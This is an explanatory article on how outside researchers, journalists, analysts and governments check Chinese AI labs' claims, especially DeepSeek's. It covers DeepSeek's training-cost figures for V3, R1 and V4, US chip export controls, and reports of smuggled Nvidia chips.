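# Outside scrutiny of Chinese frontier AI labs such as DeepSeek

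## The labs, the claims and the kinds of evidence

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that trains large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is one of a small group of Chinese frontier labs, which train general-purpose AI models that are at or near the level of the best available. These labs publish a good deal about their work, including models that anyone can download. But readers cannot easily check the labs' claims about what a model cost, which chips trained it and how it compares with American products. Since early 2025, foreign researchers, journalists, security firms, rival companies and government testers have tried to check such claims and find out what the labs leave out.

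### The labs and their models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang had co-founded, which had bought Nvidia chips to choose its trades by machine learning. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that Yang Zhilin co-founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, which used the name Zhipu until 2025, came out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes the GLM models. In January 2025 the US government put Z.ai on the Entity List of foreign firms that American companies need a licence to supply. MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in 2021, sells video generators and companion apps as well as language models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, is by far the largest of the five. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, points out that Alibaba's Qwen team was at work long before DeepSeek became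 famous. Developers around the world use the Qwen models.

DeepSeek's developer documentation (2025) lists the release dates of DeepSeek-V3 as 26 December 2024 and of R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as 20 January 2025. The V3 paper put the cost of the final training run at about 5.6 million dollars, far less than most people assumed American labs were spending. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly 600 billion dollars of market value, which Stanford HAI describe as the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Investors had bet that better models would need ever more chips, and a cheap model from a country without legal access to the best chips cast doubt on that bet.

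DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 in July and Z.ai with GLM-5.3 in August. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September and a revision, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October, which is its newest model as of early December. In December it also published a policy on when it will release a model's weights, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported. TechNode also reported that day on a new flagship from MiniMax, M4, and a new open model from Alibaba, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

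Labs usually publish performance claims when they release a model. DeepSeek said that V4.1-Flash outperformed Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on several benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 3.0 and CyberGym, and that it beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reported these results as the company's claims, which is all a news report can do on release day. Another tester using different settings might get different scores.

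### Training, open weights and hosted services

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The developer first sets the weights to random values, a step called initialisation. Chips then process trillions of words. At each point the model predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After this long first stage, the developer trains the model on example conversations and on problems with checkable answers, strengthening whatever led to a correct solution. Engineers measure the work in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so 2,000 chips running for 50 days use 2.4 million GPU-hours.

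An open-weight model's weights, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download. The developer usually keeps the training data and code private. DeepSeek offers V4.1-Flash-1017 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The model has 552 billion weights, and at one byte each they fill about 550 gigabytes, more than a single AI chip can hold in memory. The download is free, but a tester has to own or rent a server with several expensive chips to run the model.

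Most people instead use the model through a hosted service, meaning the developer's own app or programming interface (API), where the developer can add filters, keep logs and change the model without changing its name. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September all requests for its V4-Pro model would go to V4.1-Flash until a successor was ready. V4-Pro had left its preview stage only on 13 August. A researcher who tested V4-Pro through the API in August and again in late September would have compared two different models under one label, whereas a downloaded copy of the weights would have stayed the same.

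The difference between the app and the downloaded model also matters for safety, because a downloaded model comes without the app's filters and its new owner can retrain it. According to TechNode, DeepSeek's December policy is to evaluate downloadable models and hosted services separately, and to test candidates for open release without the service's safeguards. Reports on DeepSeek have often failed to distinguish results from the app, which are evidence of what its users encounter, from results from the weights, which are evidence about the model itself.

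Distillation means training a "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers to a large number of questions. The technique is ordinary, and DeepSeek used it openly in January 2025 to pass some of R1's ability to smaller Qwen and Llama models. But American companies accuse competing Chinese labs of distilling their models in violation of the companies' terms of use.

### Which chips could legally go to China

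US export controls ban sales of advanced chips to China or require a license for them, and the rules have changed almost every year. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia to stop selling its A100 and H100 chips there, according to a chronology by Gamers Nexus, a hardware review outlet, and general controls followed in October. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, weaker versions that complied with the rules. Quartz reported that DeepSeek trained its models on H800s. New rules in October 2023 covered these chips too. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* reported that the government dropped the usual grace period, so Nvidia had to stop shipping them immediately.

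Nvidia sold its next chip for China, the weaker H20, until April 2025, when Washington began to require a licence. In July Nvidia said it would resume deliveries (Caixin Global, 2025). Beijing then reportedly told Chinese firms not to buy the H20 (GPS Daily, *The US China chip war in dates*). President Trump announced a change of policy for the much stronger H200 on 8 December 2025, and a rule of 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

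| Nvidia chip | Description | When Nvidia could sell it to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Full-strength chips of the Ampere and Hopper generations | Freely until 26 August 2022 |
| A800, H800 | Versions with slower links between chips | Freely until 23 October 2023 |
| H20 | Hopper chip with much less computing power | Freely until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | Hopper chip with more memory than the H100 | By licence, case by case, since 15 January 2026 |
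| B200, B300, GB200, GB300 | Blackwell, the generation after Hopper | Never |

Permission to sell chips is weak evidence of how many arrived. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, and in November it said it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

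Chinese companies can also rent computing power. For years the controls covered the physical export of chips, but Chinese companies could generally use the same chips over the internet in a third country. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, quotes a congressman who called this "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the export rules, moved to close the gap, citing remote computing arrangements "involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). Under the new rule, a data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote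 Access* (2026).

Because of these dates, investigators need to know where and when a chip was used, as well as its model, to judge whether it is evidence of a breach. An H800 in a DeepSeek server in 2024 is consistent with a lawful purchase before October 2023. A Blackwell chip in a data centre in China points to a breach by somebody, but the same chip in Malaysia, rented in the summer of 2026, may not.

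### Where the evidence comes from

Anyone can read the labs' own technical papers, which describe a model's design, name the type of chip and often give the GPU-hours. Other teams can test the methods by trying them. For some facts, such as the length of a training run, the papers may be the only direct source. But the labs choose what to report, so a paper can give an accurate figure for one run and omit the earlier experiments. Papers also tend to be vague about where the training data came from.

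Weights are harder to embellish. Anyone with the hardware can put the same question to a model a thousand times without the developer's filters, and a sceptic can repeat the test on the same file. This makes weights the best evidence about capability, refusals and political slant. They are much weaker evidence about how a model was trained. Researchers have inferred the use of Blackwell chips from traces in published weights, but a weight file contains no purchase records or list of training texts. Future weights may also stay private. TechNode reports that DeepSeek's December policy sets three tiers of risk, and that in the highest tier the company will not publish weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

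Outsiders can partly examine the app and its servers. A security researcher can install the app, take it apart and record what data it sends and to which addresses. Occasionally a company also leaves data exposed, as DeepSeek did with a database that the security firm Wiz found in January 2025. Normally, though, researchers who record traffic to a server in China can't tell who reads the data or how long the company keeps it.

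Only the rival company that holds the customer logs can see them. OpenAI or Anthropic can look at its own customers' accounts, payments, network addresses and questions, and a group of accounts that sends huge numbers of similar questions may be collecting training material. Publishing the logs in full would expose other customers and the company's detection methods, so outsiders get a summary and have to decide how far to trust it. The logs also end when the answer is sent, so they cannot show that a lab trained on the answer or that doing so improved its model.

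Chip supply chains leave records in customs data, company registers, resellers' offers and data-centre leases. Reporters and market analysts can see some of these, and US investigators can see more because they can demand documents. One paper trail leads to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, as Tang reports. Such records can link chips to a middleman or a building, but seldom to the particular training job that ran on them.

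People who work at a lab know things that are never written down, and reporters, recruiters and former colleagues can ask them. Their answers are usually anonymous and cover only one part of the company. *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制* (李, 2026), an article on Moonshot and DeepSeek from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, opens with a pseudonymous recruit who says Kimi still seemed to have plenty of room for "storytelling". That is useful evidence of how the two labs look to job-seekers, but a chip count from the same kind of source would need support from elsewhere.

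Official records include court papers, stock-exchange filings, company registrations and sworn testimony. Many are public, and they carry more weight than a blog post because false statements in them can bring penalties. Z.ai and MiniMax have to publish accounts because they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, while DeepSeek, a private company, does not. However, official records cover only what the law requires or a committee asks about. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress after eleven hours of questioning that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but maintained that Nvidia had not known. His admission is strong evidence that chips got through, but it does not show that a given lab trained a given model on them.

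### The investigators and their interests

Rival labs have the most to gain from unflattering findings about Chinese labs. They compete with the Chinese models for customers, and some also campaign for policies that would restrict Chinese labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Proof that a Chinese lab had copied American models or trained on smuggled chips would help that argument. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because every confirmed case of smuggling makes its licensed sales to China harder to defend. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that restrictions could help Huawei, its Chinese competitor, build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

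The US government is investigator, regulator and competitor at once. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI on its pages from late 2026) tests Chinese models. The center is part of the Commerce Department, as is the bureau that enforces the chip controls. That bureau lists "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" among its objectives. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also tests frontier models. Britain is an American ally but does not run the chip controls.

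Security vendors sell protection, so an alarming report about a famous app is good advertising for them. But their technical findings are often easy to verify, because another researcher can install the same version of the app and watch its network traffic. Market analysts such as SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, sell estimates to clients with money at stake and often cannot name their sources. Academics publish their methods, which lets others correct them, but striking results help their careers, and peer review is slow for models that a company may replace within weeks. Reporters depend on people willing to talk, including officials who want a story published. Chinese reporters have closer access to the labs than foreign ones but work under state censorship.

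A group with an interest in the outcome can still report true findings, and several of these groups hold evidence that nobody else could have gathered. Their interests matter most when no one can repeat the work. When Anthropic describes a pattern in its private logs, readers largely have to take its word for it, but DeepSeek can repeat a test that CAISI runs on a downloaded DeepSeek model.

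## Checking what a model cost to train

DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 for about $5.6 million is probably the best-known claim by any Chinese lab. Outsiders can check a good part of it by finding the exact wording, seeing which costs it covers, calculating whether the chips could have done the work in the stated time, and asking what else the company must have spent. Much of the public argument in early 2025 came from comparing figures that covered different things.

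### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million in a table in its introduction. DeepSeek counted 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800 chips for pre-training, the long first stage, 119,000 for training on longer documents, and 5,000 for post-training, the stage with example conversations and problems. It then multiplied the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

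DeepSeek therefore reported chip time and converted it into money. It did not claim to have paid anyone $5.576 million. According to *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), the company mostly runs its own data centres. The assumed price is reasonable. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a paper on training methods, lists rental prices of $2.49 to $2.69 an hour in April 2026 for the H100, a similar chip. At the higher rate, V3 would have cost $7.5 million.

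DeepSeek's figures are also consistent with each other. It reported using 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and training on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.664 million GPU-hours. That would take its cluster of 2,048 chips 54 days, and DeepSeek said it took less than two months.

Directly after the total, DeepSeek stated that it covers only the official training run and leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model to see how much it contributes. The table also has no line for salaries, data or abandoned attempts. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason during post-training, but the 5,000 GPU-hours listed for that stage are far too few to include training a teacher like the R1 it later released.

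Many accounts of the figure dropped the exclusion. When the V3 paper came out, the software developer Simon Willison blogged about the model's GPU-hours and cost, and concluded that less than $6 million was now enough to train a frontier-class model. An academic paper, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), repeated the figure and described it as one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. In a Fortune article, *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, McKenna (2025) applied the figure to R1 instead of V3 and compared it with the reported cost of creating OpenAI's o1. Later in the article, McKenna quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who had noticed the exclusion and argued that only a lab that had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research could train a model for $6 million.

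### Could the chips have done the work?

A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so any training run needs a minimum number of GPU-hours. To find that minimum, an outsider first estimates the number of operations, meaning single multiplications and additions. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token.

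Each of these active weights takes part in about six operations per token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition. Working back from the error to find how each weight should change takes about four more operations. So pre-training needed roughly

6 × 37 billion active weights × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This count leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, so the true number of operations is somewhat higher. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing the operations by the seconds gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each GPU.

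Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published this check soon after R1's release. It assumed that DeepSeek used the slower of two versions of the H800, with a peak of 1,500 trillion operations a second in the 8-bit number format used for much of the training. That implies a utilisation (share of peak speed) of about 23 per cent. For the faster version, which has a peak of nearly 2,000 trillion, utilisation would be about 17 per cent.

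Even at Epoch AI's lower figure for peak GPU speed, a perfectly efficient run would have needed about 610,000 GPU-hours, or $1.2 million at DeepSeek's price per GPU-hour. DeepSeek claimed more than four times that minimum, which is physically plausible. Epoch AI called the utilisation "unspectacular" and thought it more puzzling that the run had cost so much.

Epoch AI attributed the low utilisation to traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 groups of chips, and each token had to reach eight experts in each of 58 layers. Epoch AI calculated that sending the tokens to their experts would involve about 10²⁰ bytes over the whole run, which would take more than 11 days over the cluster's slower network links. Returning the results and repeating the exchange for the learning step could push the total past the length of the run. DeepSeek reduced the problem by calculating and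 communicating at the same time, and by sending tokens to experts on nearby chips. A utilisation of 23 per cent is believable even with these measures.

The calculation relies on DeepSeek's figures for weights, training tokens and GPU-hours, and outsiders can verify only the number of weights. Epoch AI multiplied the layer sizes in the model's published configuration file and got 653 billion weights for the experts alone, which is consistent with the stated total of 671 billion. Outsiders cannot tell from the weights how many tokens DeepSeek used or how long its chips ran. If the run had taken twice as many GPU-hours as stated, the utilisation would have been about 11 per cent, which is poor but possible. If DeepSeek had understated both tokens and hours by half, the calculated utilisation would be the same, so the check would not detect the understatement.

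14.8 trillion tokens is a normal amount for a model of this size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result from general rules about how much text a model needs. Applied to V3's total size, the paper's formulas give 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. This estimate is not fully independent, because it uses DeepSeek's description of the model and an assumed chip speed.

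Sceptics had a better argument based on V3's performance. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing to train and does clearly worse on benchmarks, so some people suspected that DeepSeek had hidden part of the work. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and attributed the difference to V3's better design, most of which DeepSeek had developed and published during 2024. The figure is credible for the run it describes, though nobody outside the company has seen the logs.

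### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model in January 2025. Patel and colleagues suspected that the company was hiding how many chips it had. Eight months after the release, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which gives a training cost in its supplementary material. The revised edition of DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), contains the same cost breakdown.

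Most of the cost is for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which the model practices on problems. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason this way without example solutions. Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips, and preparing example answers took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

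The Nature paper gives enough detail to repeat the operations check for R1-Zero. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers. Epoch AI had earlier estimated from a graph that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens, but they grew longer towards the end of training, so 4,000 to 8,000 is a sensible range for the average. Epoch AI's formula counts eight operations per active weight for each token, which covers both writing the answer and learning from it. This gives about 6 to 13 × 10²¹ operations. Over 101,000 GPU-hours, that is 17 to 35 trillion operations a second per chip, a utilisation of only 1 or 2 per cent.

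The number is probably this low because a model writes an answer one token at a time, and the chips may have to wait for the longest answers in a batch. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, which works out to 650 batches in 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per batch. It capped answers at 32,768 tokens for most of the training and at 65,536 towards the end. At 50 tokens a second, roughly the speed at which customers received R1's answers, the longest permitted answers would take 11 and 22 minutes. The stated time is therefore plausible, even though the claimed chip time is far more than the arithmetic alone required.

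The disclosure also made it possible to check Epoch AI's earlier estimate that R1's additional training cost about $1 million. Epoch AI had assumed 65,536 answers per step, 128 times the real number, and had warned that this guess was the largest uncertainty. But it had also assumed that the chips would work as efficiently as in pre-training, which was much too optimistic. The two errors partly cancelled, so the estimate was only about three times too high.

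The $294,000 covers only the training that turned V3's finished base model into R1. It leaves out the cost of training V3 and of preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on A100 chips with a smaller, 30-billion-weight model. Adding R1's GPU-hours to V3's gives 2.935 million, or $5.87 million. By this accounting, Fortune's "under $6 million" for R1 was about right, although DeepSeek had published that figure for V3.

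Press coverage of the $294,000 figure was uneven. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that it came on top of about $6 million for the base model, V3, and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also noted that it excluded V3. A report carried by CTV News compared the figure with what American rivals had spent, so it compared the cost of the last stage of training one model with the full cost of training others.

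A fairer comparison is with MiniMax's M1, another Chinese reasoning model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the cost of M1's reinforcement learning as $530,000, using 512 H800 GPUs for three weeks. DeepSeek's figure is a little over half of that, so it's low but not extraordinary.

### SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion

On 31 January 2025, four days after Nvidia's share price fell, Patel and colleagues wrote that the $6 million training cost in the headlines was wrong. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. Many people took this as proof that DeepSeek had lied.

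The $5.6 million and $1.6 billion figures measure different things. The first is the rental value of 2,048 chips for about two months. The second is the purchase price of a whole fleet, which DeepSeek shared with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. The companies used the fleet for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. If it had about 50,000 chips, as SemiAnalysis believed, it could supply 438 million GPU-hours in a year, and V3's official training run would have used 0.6 per cent of that.

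Patel and colleagues did not dispute the number of GPU-hours. They accepted the sum as the chip cost of the pre-training run, but compared quoting it as the full cost to quoting the price of one part as the price of a whole product. As an example of what the sum omits, they cited the several months a team spent working on multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory V3 needs for long conversations.

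SemiAnalysis's own totals are harder to check than DeepSeek's. The public part of the article contains no calculation and names no documents, suppliers or informants. It refers readers to the firm's Accelerator Model, a commercial product, for details of the chips. The period covered by the $944 million is also unclear. Patel and colleagues expressed the most confidence in a much looser claim, that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. SemiAnalysis knows the chip industry well, so its estimate deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot tell how large the error might be.

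The full cost of developing V3 would include experiments, failed ideas and staff wages, but not the hedge fund's use of the chips, so neither figure measures it. The Decoder found estimates of the full cost ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. DeepSeek has published no accounts that could narrow the range, and even the audited accounts of listed labs such as MiniMax cover whole companies rather than individual models.

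### What American labs have disclosed

Comparing V3 with American models requires the GPU-hours of single training runs. Few American labs publish these figures, and they do so mostly for open-weight models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months before V3. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and about 6 million for Apertus-70B, a Swiss research model. The table applies DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour to all the models, although some of the chips would cost more to rent.

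| Training run | Chips | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 2.788 million | $5.6 million |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 30.84 million | $62 million |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | H100 | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| Apertus-70B | H200 | about 6 million | about $12 million |

DeepSeek's V3 cost one-eleventh as much to train as Meta's Llama because it uses about one-eleventh as many weights for each token. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, almost the same amount as DeepSeek used, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token. Six times 405 billion times 15 trillion is 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Divided by Meta's GPU-hours, that is about 330 trillion operations a second per chip, compared with 340 trillion for V3, so the two companies' chips worked at almost the same speed.

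But Llama is a poor stand-in for the best American work. Epoch AI guessed in early 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. If so, those labs could already have trained a model like V3 for a similar sum, but they had not published the GPU-hours needed to check this. The gpt-oss figure shows that OpenAI could do a run of this size by the summer of 2025. By then such a run had become easier for everyone. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by three quarters each year.

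Only rough figures are available for the closed American models. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars but give no source. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to Catenaa's *China’s DeepSeek Said It Spend $294K On Training R1 Model* (2025). It is unclear whether Altman meant a single training run or a whole research programme.

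These numbers do not support the claim that V3 cost one-fiftieth as much as its competitors. If it had, a comparable model would have cost about $280 million, more than four times the cost of Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, at the same price per GPU-hour. V3 is still a considerable achievement, since it was much cheaper than Llama 3.1 405B and probably several times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

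### DeepSeek's silence on V4

DeepSeek disclosed much less about V4. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has no cost table like the one for V3. The paper describes the training at length, including batch sizes, learning rates and token counts, but doesn't give the GPU-hours, number of chips or cost. DeepSeek's April model card (2026), a short document on the model's design, licence and data, also leaves out training costs.

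The operations formula still works because DeepSeek disclosed the number of active weights and training tokens. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. That makes 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times as many as for V3. Training the smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active weights and 32 trillion tokens, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴.

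If DeepSeek's chips had worked at the same speed as for V3, pre-training would have taken 7.9 million GPU-hours for V4-Pro and 2 million for V4-Flash. At $2 an hour, the two runs would have cost about $16 million and $4 million. There is no claim to test these projections against. DeepSeek may have used different chips, and V4's new way of processing long texts changes the amount of work per token. The true costs could easily be half or twice as much.

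Pre-training is probably also a smaller share of the total for V4 than it was for V3. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them to teach a single final model. It did not disclose how much computing this took.

V4's training went less smoothly than V3's, which DeepSeek said never had to return to an earlier saved state. With V4, DeepSeek met "notable instability challenges", including sudden jumps in the error, and going back to a saved state did not stop them from recurring. One remedy slowed training by about 20 per cent while active, but DeepSeek used it only for short periods and described the overall slowdown as negligible. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, a newsletter article, adds that efforts to use Chinese-made chips probably led to a failed training run that delayed the model by months. The formula would leave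 out such a run because it counts only the tokens used to train the finished model.

No outside analyst appears to have published a check of V4's training cost. SemiAnalysis has measured in detail how fast V4 runs on various chips. Those measurements help companies estimate what it costs to use the model, but they are little help in estimating what DeepSeek spent to train it.

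## Tracing which chips a lab has obtained

The check on V3's training cost relied on DeepSeek's own account of which chips it had used and how many. Outsiders cannot enter Chinese data centres to count chips, so they trace them through company papers, customs figures, loan contracts, court cases and people who say they know. By late 2026 they had good evidence that restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China in large numbers, but much weaker evidence about which lab had which chips.

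### Six kinds of evidence

The table lists the main kinds of evidence, starting with those a reader can check most fully. A well-placed anonymous source may still be right, and a court case may have nothing to do with the lab in question.

| Evidence | What a reader can check | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal cases | The charges, the defendants and any evidence heard in court | Which lab used the chips |
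| Procurement and financing records | Buyer, seller, price and chip model, if someone publishes the document | Whether the document is accurate, and where the seller got the chips |
| A lab's own papers | Whether the stated chips could have done the stated work | Any chips the lab leaves out |
| Supply-chain estimates | The public customs figures | Private data and many of the analysts' assumptions |
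| Statements by named officials | Who made the claim, and when | The intelligence behind it |
| Anonymous sources | Whether later evidence fits | Who the sources are, and whether they saw the chips or only heard about them |

In November 2026 the US Justice and Commerce departments counted 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But a prosecutor can prove that a defendant moved chips illegally without finding out who ended up using them.

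Procurement records can identify who uses the chips. Yang (2026) used them in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* to report on universities that the US had put on a trade blacklist. Public institutions in China often publish their tenders, but private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot do not have to, so a reporter usually needs a leaked contract to learn what those labs bought.

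### DeepSeek's H800s and the rumour about H100s

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, eight to a server. Allen explained in *Written Testimony* to a House committee that the October 2022 export rules restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of links to other chips. To comply, Nvidia left the H800's processing power almost unchanged and slowed the links inside each server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, a figure DeepSeek gives in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

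Chinese firms could buy H800s for nearly seven months before the US blocked sales, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* concluded that DeepSeek apparently bought its chips in that period.

V3's design supports DeepSeek's account that it trained the model on H800s. Engineers often split the calculation for each layer of a model among several chips, a method called tensor parallelism, but the chips then have to exchange results constantly. DeepSeek avoided this method in training because the H800's links were too slow. It also gave each server eight fast network adapters to make up for some of the lost speed. A team with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to work this way. The design is good evidence of which chips trained V3, but not of what other chips the company owned.

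In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to American labs, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s." He added that DeepSeek could not talk about them because of US export controls. Fortune (2025) reported his claim and Elon Musk's reply on X, "Obviously". Neither man gave a source in these remarks. Nvidia responded that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export rules, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. DeepSeek does not appear to have answered Wang directly, though its engineers wrote in May that the H800 was the chip "we currently use".

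SemiAnalysis published a similar number on 31 January, but for a mixture of chips. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, which they warned was "not the same as 50,000 H100". *DeepSeek*, an article on the German technology site Heise, gives their breakdown as 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s. Patel and colleagues mentioned orders for H20s, so some of those may not have arrived yet. Heise suggested that Wang had mistaken the total number of Hopper chips for the number of H100s. That is plausible, because SemiAnalysis had been discussing DeepSeek for months.

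The mistake would affect estimates of both how many chips were obtained illegally and how much computing power they provided. High-Flyer bought its A100s in 2021, before any controls, and Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 and later the H20 in China. Only the 10,000 H100s would suggest a breach of export controls, and Heise says they came from the grey market. An H20 performs roughly 15 per cent as many calculations a second as an H100, so for training the 50,000 Hopper chips would have been equivalent to about 25,000 H100s, half the number in the rumour. SemiAnalysis did not publish the evidence for its breakdown either.

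Repetition soon made the rumour look better supported. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, wrote that Wang had "confirmed" DeepSeek's use of the banned chips. In an essay quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic's Dario Amodei mentioned a report of 50,000 Hopper chips but added that "we can't be certain it is true". At most two sources, Wang and SemiAnalysis, had offered information of their own, and Wang's number may have come from SemiAnalysis. A casual reader might still have counted Musk, Amodei and the newspaper as three more.

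Online speculation also pointed to Singapore, where Nvidia reported large sales. TechPowerUp reported that US authorities looked into whether middlemen there had helped DeepSeek obtain restricted chips. Nvidia replied that its Singapore revenue figures reflect where it bills customers, so they are poor evidence of where the chips went.

### Reports of Blackwell chips at DeepSeek

The next allegation was more serious, because the US had never allowed Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources in reporting that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg's summary, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), buyers allegedly installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them. After companies that develop server equipment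 had inspected the installations, the smugglers allegedly took the equipment apart and shipped it to China.

If this is true, an inspector could have visited, found every chip in place and still missed the smuggling. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such a scheme and thought it far-fetched, but would pursue any tip. DeepSeek does not appear to have replied publicly.

In February 2026, an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably in a cluster at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, but declined to say how the government knew this and did not explain how DeepSeek had got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

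The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. This makes the claim harder to disprove, because finding no such indicators would also be consistent with it. Researchers have since looked for traces of Blackwell chips in published weights, a method that does not depend on informants.

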